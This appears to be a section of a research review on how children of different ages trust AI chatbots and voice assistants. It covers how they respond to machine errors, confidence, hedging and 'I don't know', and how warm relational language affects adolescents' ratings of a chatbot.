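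Errors may still affect obedience despite the basket result. A robot that calls a car a book may be unreliable about names, but there is no right answer about which coloured paper a basket belongs on, so the robot's past errors are irrelevant. To show that errors affect obedience, an experiment would need instructions that could be right or wrong.

### Older children and current systems

Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden tested children's trust in a current chatbot by having each child choose between asking it and asking a parent. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the study, which appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026. The researchers tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds in two waves during 2025. They gave ChatGPT's voice mode each child's name and interests, and the child chatted with it for about five minutes.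 The child then heard 21 questions and, for each one, chose whether to ask ChatGPT on an iPad or phone the parent in a nearby room. Only the chosen source answered.

Seven questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were personal, such as what the child's first word was. The other seven called for *social inference*, which means interpreting another person's behaviour, such as staring without speaking. For each type, a child's score could range from −7 (always choosing the parent) to +7 (always choosing the AI). The percentages in the table are calculated from the average scores and show the share of questions put to the AI.

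| Type of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | +2.23 (66%) | +2.09 (65%) |
| Social inference | +2.74 (70%) | +2.83 (70%) |
| Personal | −2.60 (31%) | −4.26 (20%) |

Astor and colleagues expected children to prefer the AI on facts and their parent on personal matters. They made no prediction about social inference, where children preferred the AI by about the same margin as on facts. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

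When asked who knows the most about things, 51% of the children named the AI, 23% their parents and 26% both equally. Six-year-olds were evenly divided, but only one of the 35 eight-year-olds said that the parent knew more. Eight-year-olds were also more likely to say that the AI could make mistakes (94%, compared with 82% of the whole sample, which implies about 70% of six-year-olds). Astor and colleagues call this combination a "developmental paradox".

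A child can believe both that an AI makes mistakes and that it knows more than a person about some things. A girl who thinks ChatGPT is right about planets nine times in ten and her father seven times in ten will agree that it makes mistakes and still ask it about planets. The older children thought more highly of the AI's knowledge than the younger ones did, but both groups asked it almost the same share of their factual questions, and the eight-year-olds asked it fewer personal questions.

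The AI also had some advantages in the study. Children spent longer getting used to it than to talking with their parent over the phone, and its novelty may have appealed to them. Astor and colleagues add that they drew all the families from one fairly homogeneous academic city, tested the two age groups in separate waves, and did not ask the children to explain their choices.

In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman summarise their wider research. They report that by age seven, children often prefer technological sources to peers, teachers and other adults for science facts, current events and even predictions about the future, though the children know little about how the devices work.

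Girouard and Gelman also asked children aged 4 to 17, and adults, how acceptable it was for someone to track the location of another person's belongings. Children under about 11 thought almost entirely about its usefulness for finding lost things and showed no unease, while adults were consistently negative. The younger children were also untroubled by a stranger looking through someone's online photographs, even though this did not benefit the owner, and they often held users responsible for what happened to information put online. These answers concern privacy more than accuracy, so they bear on relational trust. A nine-year-old who is not worried by a device that reports her location may also not worry about a companion storing what she confides.

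Children can prefer a machine well before age seven. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 310 US children aged four to six over video calls. In the first experiment, 143 children chose between a voice assistant and "a child like you", and in the second, 167 chose between an assistant and a teacher. The assistant was Alexa, Siri or Google Home, whichever the child knew best. For each of five science topics, children said which source they would ask, then heard the experimenter read an explanation from each and said which they preferred. One source always gave a real explanation, such as that fish take in oxygen through their gills, while the other gave a circular one, such as that fish breathe under water and do not live on land.

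Children preferred to ask the assistant rather than the peer or the teacher, and they also preferred its explanations. Haber and colleagues conclude that children "seem to ignore explanation quality" when the source is a voice assistant. This fits their first experiment, but it fits the second less well, because quality evidently mattered there, when the assistant had a credible rival. Across the five topics, children were more likely to favour the assistant's explanations when those were the real ones. When asked at the end who was better at answering science questions, children chose the assistant if it had given the real explanations, but were evenly divided if the teacher had.

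The preference is harder to interpret because the child knew the assistant, while the teacher was an anonymous picture. The experimenter also asked whose explanation the child *liked*, and a child can like an explanation without believing it. The study tested circular explanations, which are uninformative but not wrong, so it does not show how children respond to a machine's errors. Six-year-olds leaned further towards the teacher than four-year-olds did, perhaps because they had spent more time in school.

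### Whether older children trust machines too much

The evidence that trust in machines rises with age is therefore mixed. Girouard and Gelman's research and the Uppsala children's opinions of ChatGPT's knowledge support the claim, but the Uppsala children's choices do not. The youngest children in Haber and colleagues' and Stower and colleagues' studies also favored machines most. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites work that may explain some of the disagreement. Younger children are more swayed by features that make a machine seem human, whereas older children are more likely to trust the information it provides. A five-year-old and a nine-year-old could therefore trust the same device equally, but for different reasons.

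None of these studies compared children's trust with how often the machine was right, so even a clear rise in trust with age would not prove that children trust machines too much. A current chatbot is very probably more accurate than most parents about the distance to the moon, so an eight-year-old who asks it is choosing sensibly. Asking it why a classmate has gone quiet might be a bad choice, since her mother may know the classmate.

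The simplest explanation for the conflict is that children trust machines until they see them fail. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this in *3- to 6-Year-Old Children’s Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, a study in a Chinese kindergarten. They showed 90 children aged four to six and 30 adults videos of a woman, Yuanyuan, and a smart speaker, Xiaoai, answering the same questions differently. With no track record for either, participants generally preferred the speaker, six-year-olds more strongly than four- and five-year-olds, and adults most strongly. In a second experiment, a new group of 90 children aged three to five and 30 adults first saw one of the two get familiar names wrong, for example calling trousers "shoes". They then favoured whichever had been accurate, and the preference for the speaker disappeared if it had made the errors.

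The adults trusted the speaker most when they had seen no errors, but when it had been wrong, they were more willing than the children to ask the woman instead. High initial trust can evidently be followed by a steep fall after visible errors, and the fall is not necessarily a sign of immaturity. Flanagan and colleagues (2024) found that school-age children were more sceptical of an inaccurate robot than adults were.

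However, the experimenter told participants in advance which source would be right and which wrong, and this probably helped make the effect of accuracy far larger than is usual in selective-trust experiments. Six-year-olds, the children who had trusted the speaker most, did not take part in the second experiment. The two sources also had opposite records, so the results cannot show whether an error reduces trust in a machine more than trust in a person.

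Outside the laboratory, a child may notice very few of the errors a good chatbot makes. Suppose it answers 5% of her questions wrongly, she already knows the answers to a fifth of them, and the errors are spread evenly. She will catch about one mistake in every 100 questions. After 50 questions, she will have received two or three wrong answers on average, but there is a 61% chance that she has noticed none. Errors on social questions are even harder to notice, because these questions often have no single answer that she could check.

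A child might not blame a machine even when it visibly fails. Haber and colleagues cite studies in which children rephrased their questions to voice assistants until they got an accurate answer. Rephrasing makes sense when a device has misheard, but a child who always blames the wording will never trust the answers less. Nobody has tested how often that happens with current chatbots.

### Asking, kinds of question, beliefs and culture

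Another possible explanation is that children are more willing to ask a machine than to believe it. Haber and colleagues let about 30 five- and six-year-olds ask an Amazon Echo or a person about obscure animals. The children asked the Echo more often, but then showed no significant preference between the two sources' answers. The Uppsala study measured only asking, so its children might have shown the same gap if they had heard answers from both ChatGPT and their parent. This cannot explain everything, because in the experiment with Xiaoai and Yuanyuan, Li and colleagues asked participants whom they wanted to consult, whom they trusted and what they finally thought the answer was, and six-year-olds trusted the speaker more than younger children did on all three measures.

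Researchers have tested the effect of question type more thoroughly, and it is large when the question is about the child herself. The Uppsala children turned to their parents for personal matters. According to Li and colleagues, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found that almost all seven- and eight-year-olds considered people the better source of personal information. Results for other questions are less consistent. Li and colleagues' participants were slightly less willing to ask the speaker about the customs of an invented ethnic group than about the names of invented objects, although the type of question had no reliable effect on whose answer they accepted. The Uppsala children were as willing to ask ChatGPT about other people's behaviour as about facts. Both studies included social questions, but the Uppsala result is more surprising because a parent's experience helps much more with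 a classmate's puzzling behaviour than with foreign customs.

The studies also differ on questions about the future. In another experiment by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, seven- to ten-year-olds trusted Google about the past and present but thought that neither Google nor a person could answer questions about the future. Girouard and Gelman now include predictions among the things for which children often prefer technology. These findings may be compatible, because children can prefer a machine's forecast to a person's without believing either. In any case, the type of question cannot be the main reason children stop relying on inaccurate machines, because the preschoolers in the error experiments were mostly learning the names of objects, a factual matter on which machines should have an advantage.

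How much trust children lose after one error could also depend on where they think the machine gets its information. A child who thinks a chatbot copies from an encyclopaedia might treat a wrong answer as a misprint, while one who thinks it makes up likely-sounding sentences has reason to doubt its other answers. Some indirect evidence supports this. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* cites an intervention that taught young people how conversational agents are programmed and where they get their information, after which participants described changes in their trust, including in the agents' competence and integrity. Geng and colleagues' interviews measured a related belief, about agency, but did not change it. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to give children different accounts of a machine's sources and then show them all the same error.

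No study has tested culture directly by giving children in several countries the same task, device and accuracy records. Children in Singapore and China were the most lenient toward inaccurate people, perhaps because they learn to defer to adults. But Canadian three-year-olds also hesitated to side with an accurate robot against an inaccurate person, which makes a purely cultural explanation less likely. Countries are also hard to compare because the studies used different devices in different years. Most of the Singaporean children had probably never met a robot like NAO, whereas a Swedish eight-year-old in 2025 could have been hearing about ChatGPT since she was five or six. Li and Yow expected that children with more exposure to smart machines might come to see robots as intelligent and reliable.

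### Finding a chatbot's errors without help

The machine's mistakes in the naming experiments were obvious, but a chatbot usually makes its mistakes in fluent sentences about something the child is still learning. She may not notice an error, and she can't adjust her trust until she does.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, built a biology game in which a chatbot gave partly wrong suggestions to children aged eight to ten. Of the 11 children with usable sessions, only one accepted the suggestion. Five questioned it, three looked for evidence and two made no choice. Of the five who questioned it, one pointed to evidence from the game, three explained what was wrong with the idea and one simply disagreed. The children had help, however, because they had read a card about the topic and made their own judgment before the chatbot spoke. The game then offered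 them the options of accepting, questioning or seeking evidence, which a child doing homework doesn't get.

Liu and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner while keeping its suggestions the same. All four children with a friendly, partner-like version questioned it directly, while those with a plainer, tool-like version were more inclined to look for evidence. With about four children per version, this difference is at most a reason to run a larger study, though it counts against assuming that a friendly manner always makes children more compliant.

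Whether children catch an AI's mistakes seems to depend more on their knowledge of the subject than on general wariness. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily caught ChatGPT's mistakes about them, and noticed when an image generator gave a character six fingers. Children were more likely to overtrust the AI on unfamiliar subjects, and what looked like an explanation of its reasoning could mislead them further.

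Adolescents have the same difficulty. In *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024), 19 high-school students in seven groups used ChatGPT during a physics lab. In most exchanges, the groups seemed to take its answers as true. One group knew almost nothing about waves or the physics of sound, so it had little basis for challenging the answers. Another thought ChatGPT could be trusted because it knew about earlier research, while a third said it might not fully trust answers without sources. Chatbots have improved greatly since then and should make fewer errors in school physics. But students will then get less practice at finding errors, and the errors that remain will involve more advanced physics.

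None of these three studies ran the experiment that is still needed. It would let children talk freely with a current chatbot that makes errors at known points, without prompting them to check, and record whether they notice the errors and what they believe afterwards. A comparison group would need to hear the same errors from a person, because a child who misses a chatbot's error about sound waves might well miss the same error from her teacher.

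## Signals of fallibility: how children read confidence, doubt and ignorance

A child who can't spot a chatbot's errors might still avoid being misled if the chatbot showed her where it was likely to be wrong. A *fallibility signal* is anything a source says or does to show that it may be, or has been, wrong. Four kinds matter for AI companions. A source can say "I don't know" instead of answering. It can *hedge*, which means giving an answer but marking it as doubtful, as in "I think it might be eight". It can admit an error afterwards. Or it can carry a standing warning, such as a line under the chat window saying that the system makes mistakes.

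When a companion says "I don't know", the child has no false answer to believe, and when it hedges, she has a reason to doubt the answer it gives. An admission of error comes later, when she may already have copied the answer into her homework. In the sticker game, Tracy's "I made a mistake" had no detectable effect on whether children followed her next claim. A standing warning applies equally to every answer, so it can't help a child tell good answers from bad ones. Nearly all the Swedish eight-year-olds agreed that AI can make mistakes, but they still took most of their factual questions to ChatGPT.

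Most of the research concerns ignorance and hedging, in children under nine who were listening to people.

### Calibrated confidence

A source has *calibrated confidence* if it sounds sure when it is likely to be right and unsure when it is not. Suppose three talking toys each answer ten questions about animals and get six right. The first toy always sounds sure. The second sounds sure about five answers, all of them right, and unsure about the other five, of which one is right. The third sounds unsure about five answers picked at random. A child who believes only sure answers will accept four falsehoods from the first toy, none from the second, and two on average from the third.

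| Toy | Child who believes every answer | Child who believes only sure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always sure | 6 true, 4 false | 6 true, 4 false |
| Unsure mostly when wrong | 6 true, 4 false | 5 true, 0 false |
| Unsure at random | 6 true, 4 false | 3 true, 2 false on average |

All three toys are equally accurate, so a child who only counts right and wrong answers has no reason to prefer any of them. The second toy's hedges protect her only if she heeds them, and then she also misses the one true answer it was unsure about. The third toy hedges as much as the second, but 40% of its sure answers are false, the same share as for the toy that never hedges.

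### Confident errors and wrong guesses

To make good use of the second toy, a child has to judge how often it is right and whether it is right more often when it sounds confident. *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) separated these two judgments in five experiments. In the basic version, a woman introduces a machine that plays music when the right block is placed on it. She says which of two blocks is better, and adds either that she knows or that she is just guessing. After she leaves, an assistant tries each block six times. Her block never works and the other always does. The woman then returns with two new blocks and, whatever she said before, now says that she knows which is better.

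When a speaker makes an error, someone who only counts errors should trust her equally whether she was guessing or had said "I know", but someone who considers whether her confidence matches her accuracy should trust her more if she was guessing. In that case, she has not yet been wrong when she said "I know".

The researchers built a mathematical model of an ideal learner in this situation. It includes three facts about the woman that the learner cannot see. *General knowledge* is whether she generally knows about such blocks. *Specific knowledge* is whether she knows about one particular block, which is likely if she has general knowledge and unlikely otherwise. *Self-knowledge* is whether she can tell what she knows from what she doesn't. The learner sees only what she claims, how sure she says she is, and what the blocks do.

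Probabilities connect the hidden facts to the visible ones. If the woman knows about a block, her claim about it is right 99% of the time, and if she doesn't, it is right half the time. If she has self-knowledge, she nearly always says "I know" when she does know and "I'm guessing" when she doesn't. If she lacks it, she says one or the other at random. The learner then works backwards with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs:

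P(G, S | data) ∝ P(G) × P(S) × P(data | G, S)

G stands for general knowledge, S for self-knowledge, and ∝ for "is proportional to". A view of the woman becomes more believable if it was plausible to begin with and would have made the observed events likely.

The values that best fitted the adults' choices include an 80% starting chance that she has self-knowledge. With those values, and with her statement treated as one claim about each block, the formula gives a chance of about 21% after a confident error and about 93% after a wrong guess. The estimate of her general knowledge starts at 98% and falls further after the guess, to about 8%, than after the confident error, to 34%. But her next "I know" about a single block would be right about 87% of the time if she had guessed before, and 73% if she had been confidently wrong. An ideal learner would therefore think the guesser more ignorant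 but trust her more when she says she is sure. Other starting values fit the adults' choices nearly as well, so the exact percentages matter less than their order.

Adults behaved much like this learner. Among 296 adults recruited online, the odds of accepting the woman's choice of new block were about a third as high if she had been confidently wrong as if she had guessed wrong. The difference disappeared when the evidence against her was weaker (her block worked on two tries out of six and the other on two out of three), which is reasonable because she might just have been unlucky. In a second experiment, with 277 adults, her earlier confidence made no difference if her first claim had been right. In another, 101 adults heard two women. Those who had seen one guess wrong and the other be confidently wrong later favoured the guesser by more than two to one.

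Gelpí and colleagues then tested which parts of the model they needed to explain each age group's responses. Without self-knowledge, the model's learner takes every "I know" as true. Without general knowledge, the learner ignores an error about one block when judging the next. The data from the 296 adults overwhelmingly favored the full model over both simpler versions.

Three-year-olds seemed to use little of either. Of the 40 who heard the woman's advice and saw no evidence, 85% chose the block she recommended, with no clear difference between "I know" and "I'm guessing". Another 78 saw evidence against her. They dropped the block that had failed, but about 80% took her advice on the new pair, nearly as many as if she had never been wrong. The version of the model without self-knowledge fitted their choices best, but only slightly better than a version with neither kind of knowledge.

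Gelpí and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with four-year-olds by Bridgers and colleagues. The children lost some trust in a woman who had been wrong, but no more if she had been confident than if she had been guessing. The model without self-knowledge again fitted best, though the odds favouring it over the full model were only about three to one. The comparison also penalises models for extra variables, so it could have missed a small effect of calibration.

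The fifth experiment gave four-year-olds an easier comparison by putting two women side by side. Before seeing any evidence, about 72% sided with a woman who was sure over one who was guessing. Another 49 children saw a guesser and a confident speaker both recommend the same useless block. When both women then claimed to know about new blocks and disagreed, the children split almost evenly (55% to 45%). The model with neither kind of knowledge fitted best this time, but that is weak evidence that four-year-olds ignore accuracy. Both women had been equally wrong, so even a child who tracked accuracy perfectly would have had no reason to prefer one.

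### Unjustified confidence and justified doubt

Slightly older children can fail in the same way. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, by Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011), told five- and six-year-olds and adults about two witnesses to a broken window. One was sure that it was sunny, the ball was red and Tyler hit it. The other was sure that it was sunny and Kenny hit the ball, but said the ball was only "maybe" blue. At first, both age groups tended to believe the witness who was sure of everything. They then learned that it had been sunny but the ball was white. Each witness had now been right about the weather and wrong about the ball's color, but the second had been unsure about the color. Adults switched to her, while the children stayed with the witness who had sounded surer.

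Adults also could no longer use calibration when they had to do a second task at the same time. The comparison evidently takes some mental effort, because a listener has to remember what each person said, how sure each was and which statements proved false. A four-year-old may find this too hard even if she understands that people can be sure and still be wrong.

*Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) made the reason for doubt easier to see. In its first experiment, 502 children aged 3 to 12 watched two women say what was in four closed boxes, one confidently and one hesitantly. For some children, both women had looked inside, so the confident one had good reason to be sure. For the others, neither had looked, and the experimenter explained that both women's answers were wrong. The children then chose which woman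 to learn from about strange animals that both women had now seen.

| Age | Chose the confident woman when both had looked | Chose her when neither had looked |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 53% | 51% |
| 5–6 | 57% | 48% |
| 7 and over | 55% | 51% |

The two older groups stopped preferring the confident woman when her confidence had no basis, although the difference among those aged seven and over is only just detectable. They didn't come to prefer the woman who had been right to hesitate. Calibration had a clearer effect on which woman the children called smarter, starting a little before age five.

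A second experiment, with 84 children aged four to eight, compared two confident women, only one of whom had looked in the boxes. Fifty-eight percent of the time, children preferred to learn new things from the woman who had looked, and even the four-year-olds did so slightly more often than chance. Birch and colleagues conclude that children notice unjustified confidence from about age four. However, the woman who had looked also knew more and was probably right about the boxes, so a child could prefer her without thinking about confidence. In the third experiment, both women hesitated, but only one had good reason to, because she hadn't looked. Even seven- and eight-year-olds didn't prefer to learn from her.

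The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Children begin to distrust baseless confidence at around age five, if they can see why it is baseless, but they begin to value justified doubt a good deal later. Gelpí and colleagues cite research in which children from about age seven thought better of people who did not overstate what they knew, while younger children had no consistent preference.

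Young children can also give a speaker's accuracy more weight than their confidence. UBC News' *Concordia-UBC research reveals that children as young as five can gauge when adults are overconfident* (2014) describes an experiment by Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch with 96 four- and five-year-olds. The children heard one speaker say hesitantly that whales live in the water and another confidently say something false about whales. When the two speakers later disagreed about an unfamiliar animal, four-year-olds chose between them at random, but five-year-olds sided with the hesitant speaker who had been right.

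Children as young as four can work out who knows something from what people do. In *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022) had one puppet name the animal under a cup before lifting it and another name it afterwards. Both were always right. Of 64 four- and five-year-olds, 75% judged that the first puppet would know what was under the last cup. Young children may therefore find it easier to judge a source by how it got its answer than by how sure it sounds.

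In pilot sessions for these experiments, Birch and colleagues did not reveal that both women were wrong about the boxes, and some children explained the confident woman's certainty by supposing that she must have peeked. A child has even more reason to suppose that an AI companion connected to the internet has looked somewhere the child can't see.

### When not knowing is the right answer

Kushnir and Koenig found in 2017 that whether preschoolers will learn from a speaker who has said "I don't know" depends on who else is available. With no accurate speaker to compare, children would learn new information from someone who had professed ignorance, but not from someone who had been wrong. They treated ignorance about one thing as compatible with knowledge of another. But Koenig and Harris reported in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (2005) that when an ignorant speaker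 and a knowledgeable one disagree, preschoolers favour the knowledgeable one.

Children find it much harder to see that admitting ignorance can be the better answer. In *The better part of not knowing*, Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015) use the term *virtuous ignorance* for an admission that nobody could know something. They asked just over a hundred children aged five to ten, and 53 adults, to choose the better of two experts. When the question was how many leaves there are on all the trees in the world, for instance, one expert gave an exact number in the hundreds of trillions, and the other said that it was not possible to answer precisely. Kindergarteners chose the expert who admitted ignorance only 28% of the time and first-graders 27%. The figure rose to 47% in grades two and three, 74% in grades four to six, and 90% among adults.

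In a second experiment, children aged five to eight first rated how hard it would be to find out numbers like the count of leaves. They recognised that some would be very hard, but still chose the expert who claimed to know them exactly, so ignorance of the difficulty doesn't fully explain the younger children's choices. Kominsky and colleagues suggest that young children find a confident, precise answer so attractive that they can't set it aside, even when they know enough to reject it. Birch and colleagues caution that a nine-year-old who picks "I don't know" may only be avoiding the expert who said something absurd, rather than admiring the honest one.

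Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues (2025), in *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, repeated the task with pairs of smart speakers for 124 children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents. From about age eight, children chose "I don't know" most of the time for unknowable questions about the future, such as the most popular boys' name in three years. They did so consistently for unknowable numbers, such as the blades of grass in New York State, only from about age ten. When children judged people in Kominsky and colleagues' research, they accepted ignorance earlier for numbers and later for the future. Perhaps children think machines are excellent at working out numbers but no better than people at predicting the future.

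Children who were familiar with smart speakers were more likely to accept the impossibly exact answers, particularly at older ages. Experience with a device that nearly always has an answer may teach children to expect one. But the study did not assign speakers at random, and families that own them may differ in other ways. It also measured which speaker children thought was better, not whether they believed the count of blades of grass.

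When a question did have an answer, children of all ages strongly preferred the speaker that gave it. A companion therefore doesn't improve a child's opinion of it by refusing a question she thinks it should be able to answer. In 2019 research by Silvia Lovato, reported by MIT Technology Review, children found voice assistants less trustworthy when the assistants answered "I don't know" to questions about unicorns or Santa. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues cite earlier work in which such replies frustrated young children, while older ones were more willing to move on. Later research, including their own, has not tested whether repeated refusals from a current chatbot reduce a child's trust.

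### Errors that children can catch

Children can also learn caution from errors that come with no signal. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) tested this with 122 children aged four to seven in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*. In the first experiment, 60 children judged ten statements about animals in an electronic book. Half the children saw only true statements, and the rest saw some false ones. The children knew enough about animals to catch nearly all the errors. They then heard that all "zorpies", which are cartoon aliens, have exactly three eyes under their glasses. They could accept or reject the claim at once, or first remove the glasses from up to 20 zorpies.

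Children who had heard only true statements checked 2.17 zorpies on average, while those who had also heard false ones checked 6.63. In that latter group, though, some children checked only a few zorpies and others checked all 20. In the second experiment, each statement came in a different voice, as though from a separate search result, and the share of false statements ranged from none to 80%. The 62 children checked more when more of the statements were false, and older children adjusted their checking more than younger ones.

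The claim that all zorpies have three eyes was true, so extra checking did not change most children's answers. But if two of the 20 zorpies had had a different number of eyes, a child who checked two at random would have found an exception about 19% of the time, and a child who checked seven about 59% of the time. Orticio and colleagues ran a more detailed simulation of this kind and argue that shielding children from every falsehood may make them less sceptical.

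This finding is not a reason for companions to make mistakes on purpose. The exercise worked because the errors were easy to detect, and a chatbot's errors usually are not. Lifting a pair of cartoon glasses to check a claim also takes a second and always gives a reliable answer, while checking a claim about sound waves might take half an hour. Errors about animals made the children more careful with claims about aliens, but did not teach them which source to doubt. If one toy is unreliable and another excellent, the same habit could lead a child to trust the excellent one too little. A short lesson using planted mistakes, with the answers revealed straight afterwards, would be closer to what Orticio and colleagues tested.

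### The confidence children choose for a chatbot

Choosing between two speakers shows which one a child prefers, but not how she thinks a trustworthy machine should sound. To study this, *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (September 2026) had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build 119 chatbots. A slider set each chatbot's confidence. The chatbot hedged openly at level 1, suggested answers and told the user to verify them at level 2, and stated answers flatly at level 3. A separate slider set its transparency, or how readily it explained its limits and sources.

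| Builders | Chatbots | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle school (10–13) | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school (14–18) | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Both younger groups chose more confidence for their chatbots than the high-school students did, while the high-school students chose more transparency. No elementary-school child chose the lowest confidence level. All the students had taken lessons that covered AI mistakes, so knowing in general that chatbots can be wrong did not lead the younger ones to build chatbots that sounded less sure. This is another reason to doubt that a standing warning would help them much.

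Students aged 10 to 13 designed 10 of their 34 hobby chatbots to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student explained that such a chatbot needed very high confidence to play its part, while a chatbot for schoolwork should have medium confidence so that users could correct it. Another called both of their chatbots trustworthy, including the one built to mislead, because "they both do what they're meant to do". A child who says this may understand calibration well but use "trustworthy" to mean something closer to "works as designed".

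The age comparison is also weak. The youngest children took part in a summer programme at school, the middle group in a two-day camp and the oldest in weekly online sessions. The groups did different activities, and the youngest used a different version of the software. Any of these differences could have influenced the settings. The high-school students also made only 17 chatbots in total.

### Whether admitting doubt leads to calibrated trust

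Admitting doubt will lead children to trust a companion correctly only if the companion expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. The child must also notice the doubt, believe the doubtful answer less and go on believing the sure ones. She must also not abandon the companion for one that never sounds unsure.

The system determines whether a companion expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong. It is easy to make a chatbot sound modest, and the slider in the chatbot-building study did so by changing the wording of the answers without improving the model's ability to detect its own errors. A companion adjusted only in this way is like the toy that hedges at random, and a child would be right to conclude that its hedges mean nothing.

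Most children can probably notice doubt by about age four. Gelpí and colleagues cite evidence that two-year-olds already learn selectively from people who look confident, and more than 80% of the children in Birch and colleagues' first experiment remembered which woman had hesitated. But the hesitant speakers in these experiments shrugged, frowned and drew out their words. A companion that says "it may be" in its usual cheerful voice, or puts the phrase in the middle of a paragraph, gives a child far fewer cues, and none of these experiments tested doubt in that form.

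Children who notice doubt don't necessarily reject the answer. Three-year-olds accepted a lone speaker's guess about as readily as her knowledge. Even among adults, 79% chose a woman's block when she said she was guessing, compared with 97% when she said she knew. This was reasonable, since they had to choose a block and had only her guess to go on. A child with a homework question and one chatbot is in a similar position, and may well write down the hedged answer. However, *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* cites research in which learners adopted fewer incorrect answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty.

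The evidence suggests that expressing doubt about some answers does little harm to children's trust in the confident ones and, among young children, little good. The preschoolers in Kushnir and Koenig's study still learned from a person who had admitted ignorance. The four-year-olds with the music machine held a wrong guess against a woman just as much as a confident error. There is therefore little reason to expect that a companion's honest hedging will make a young child trust it more when it is sure.

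The most serious objection is that a young child may simply prefer a confident rival. Four-year-olds sided with a speaker who was sure over one who was guessing, and five- and six-year-olds stayed with the more confident witness even after learning that she had been wrong about the ball. Most children under about eight chose an expert who claimed to have counted something that can't be counted. If one app hedges and another bluffs, these children will probably turn to the one that bluffs, and the honest app's maker will have a commercial reason to make it hedge less. The objection matters less for a child with one AI toy and nobody else in the room. A visible record of accuracy can also outweigh the preference for confidence, at least from age five, as when children sided with the hesitant speaker who was right about whales.

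Children of different ages therefore need different things from a companion. Hedged answers do little to protect three- and four-year-olds, who may find a guess as persuasive as a fact. If the companion instead says "I don't know. Let's ask a grown-up", the child has nothing false to remember. The companion should also answer only where it is very reliable, because children this age are unlikely to notice its mistakes or to trust it much less afterwards.

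Five- to seven-year-olds can make more use of a companion's doubt if the reason for it is concrete. "I can't see your drawing, so I don't know what colour it is" gives such a reason, as the unopened boxes did, but "I may be mistaken" does not. Children this age also check answers readily when checking is easy, so a companion could invite them to count the legs in a photograph of a spider before accepting its answer. When a question has no possible answer, the companion should say so and explain why, though many of these children will still prefer a number. A prompt to check with an adult remains useful for anything important, provided an adult is there.

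From about age eight, and more reliably from ten, children can appreciate an "I don't know" that comes with an explanation. Hedges also become more useful to them, if there are only a few and each is attached to a particular claim and comes with a way to check it. A ten-year-old can use "I'm sure about the date but not about the number of ships, so look that up in your book". A child who has grown up with smart speakers may need more persuading that some questions can't be answered exactly.

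There is very little evidence on adolescents. The calibration experiments tested children up to age 12 and adults, but no one in between, and the 15 high-school students who built chatbots were choosing settings rather than deciding what to believe. Teenagers may handle doubt as adults do, but adults managed it only when nothing else occupied their attention. A tired fifteen-year-old deep in a long conversation may have little attention to spare for a hedge. If a companion's answer about something like a medicine dose is uncertain, it would do better to withhold the answer and direct her to a pharmacist or another person who can check.

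## Warmth and honesty about being a machine

Unlike a well-placed hedge, much of what a companion says doesn't help a child judge how likely its answers are to be right. A companion that is right half the time can say "I'm always here for you" as easily as one that is right 95% of the time. If hearing this makes her believe more of the companion's answers, her trust has risen for a reason unrelated to its reliability.

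The evidence on whether this happens comes mainly from adolescents who read chat transcripts and children aged six to nine who looked at pictures of robots, and neither group saw a machine make a mistake.

### Two replies to a bad day

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 US adolescents aged 11 to 15 to read two transcripts and rate the chatbot in each. One parent of each adolescent also read them. In both transcripts, a pupil complains that the others in a group project ignored the pupil's ideas, and the chatbot encourages the pupil to talk to them about it. The researchers generated both transcripts with GPT-4.5, kept them to 175 and 179 words, and showed them in random order.

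The *relational* chatbot spoke in the first person, claimed feelings and made commitments. It said it hated what had happened and was proud of the pupil, and it told the pupil, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The *transparent* chatbot was kind but impersonal. It pointed out that AI doesn't experience feelings, and it described how students in general react to being overlooked.

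| Adolescents' average rating (1 to 5) | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Kim and colleagues found statistically significant differences on every measure except helpfulness. They conclude that relational language mainly changes how adolescents feel about a chatbot, and not necessarily how useful they think it is. The averages fit this conclusion less well, because the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust. With a sample of this size, both gaps would be significant in a simple comparison of averages. The helpfulness gap was not significant in a model that also adjusted for background characteristics such as age. The adolescents may just have thought the relational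 chatbot was better overall.

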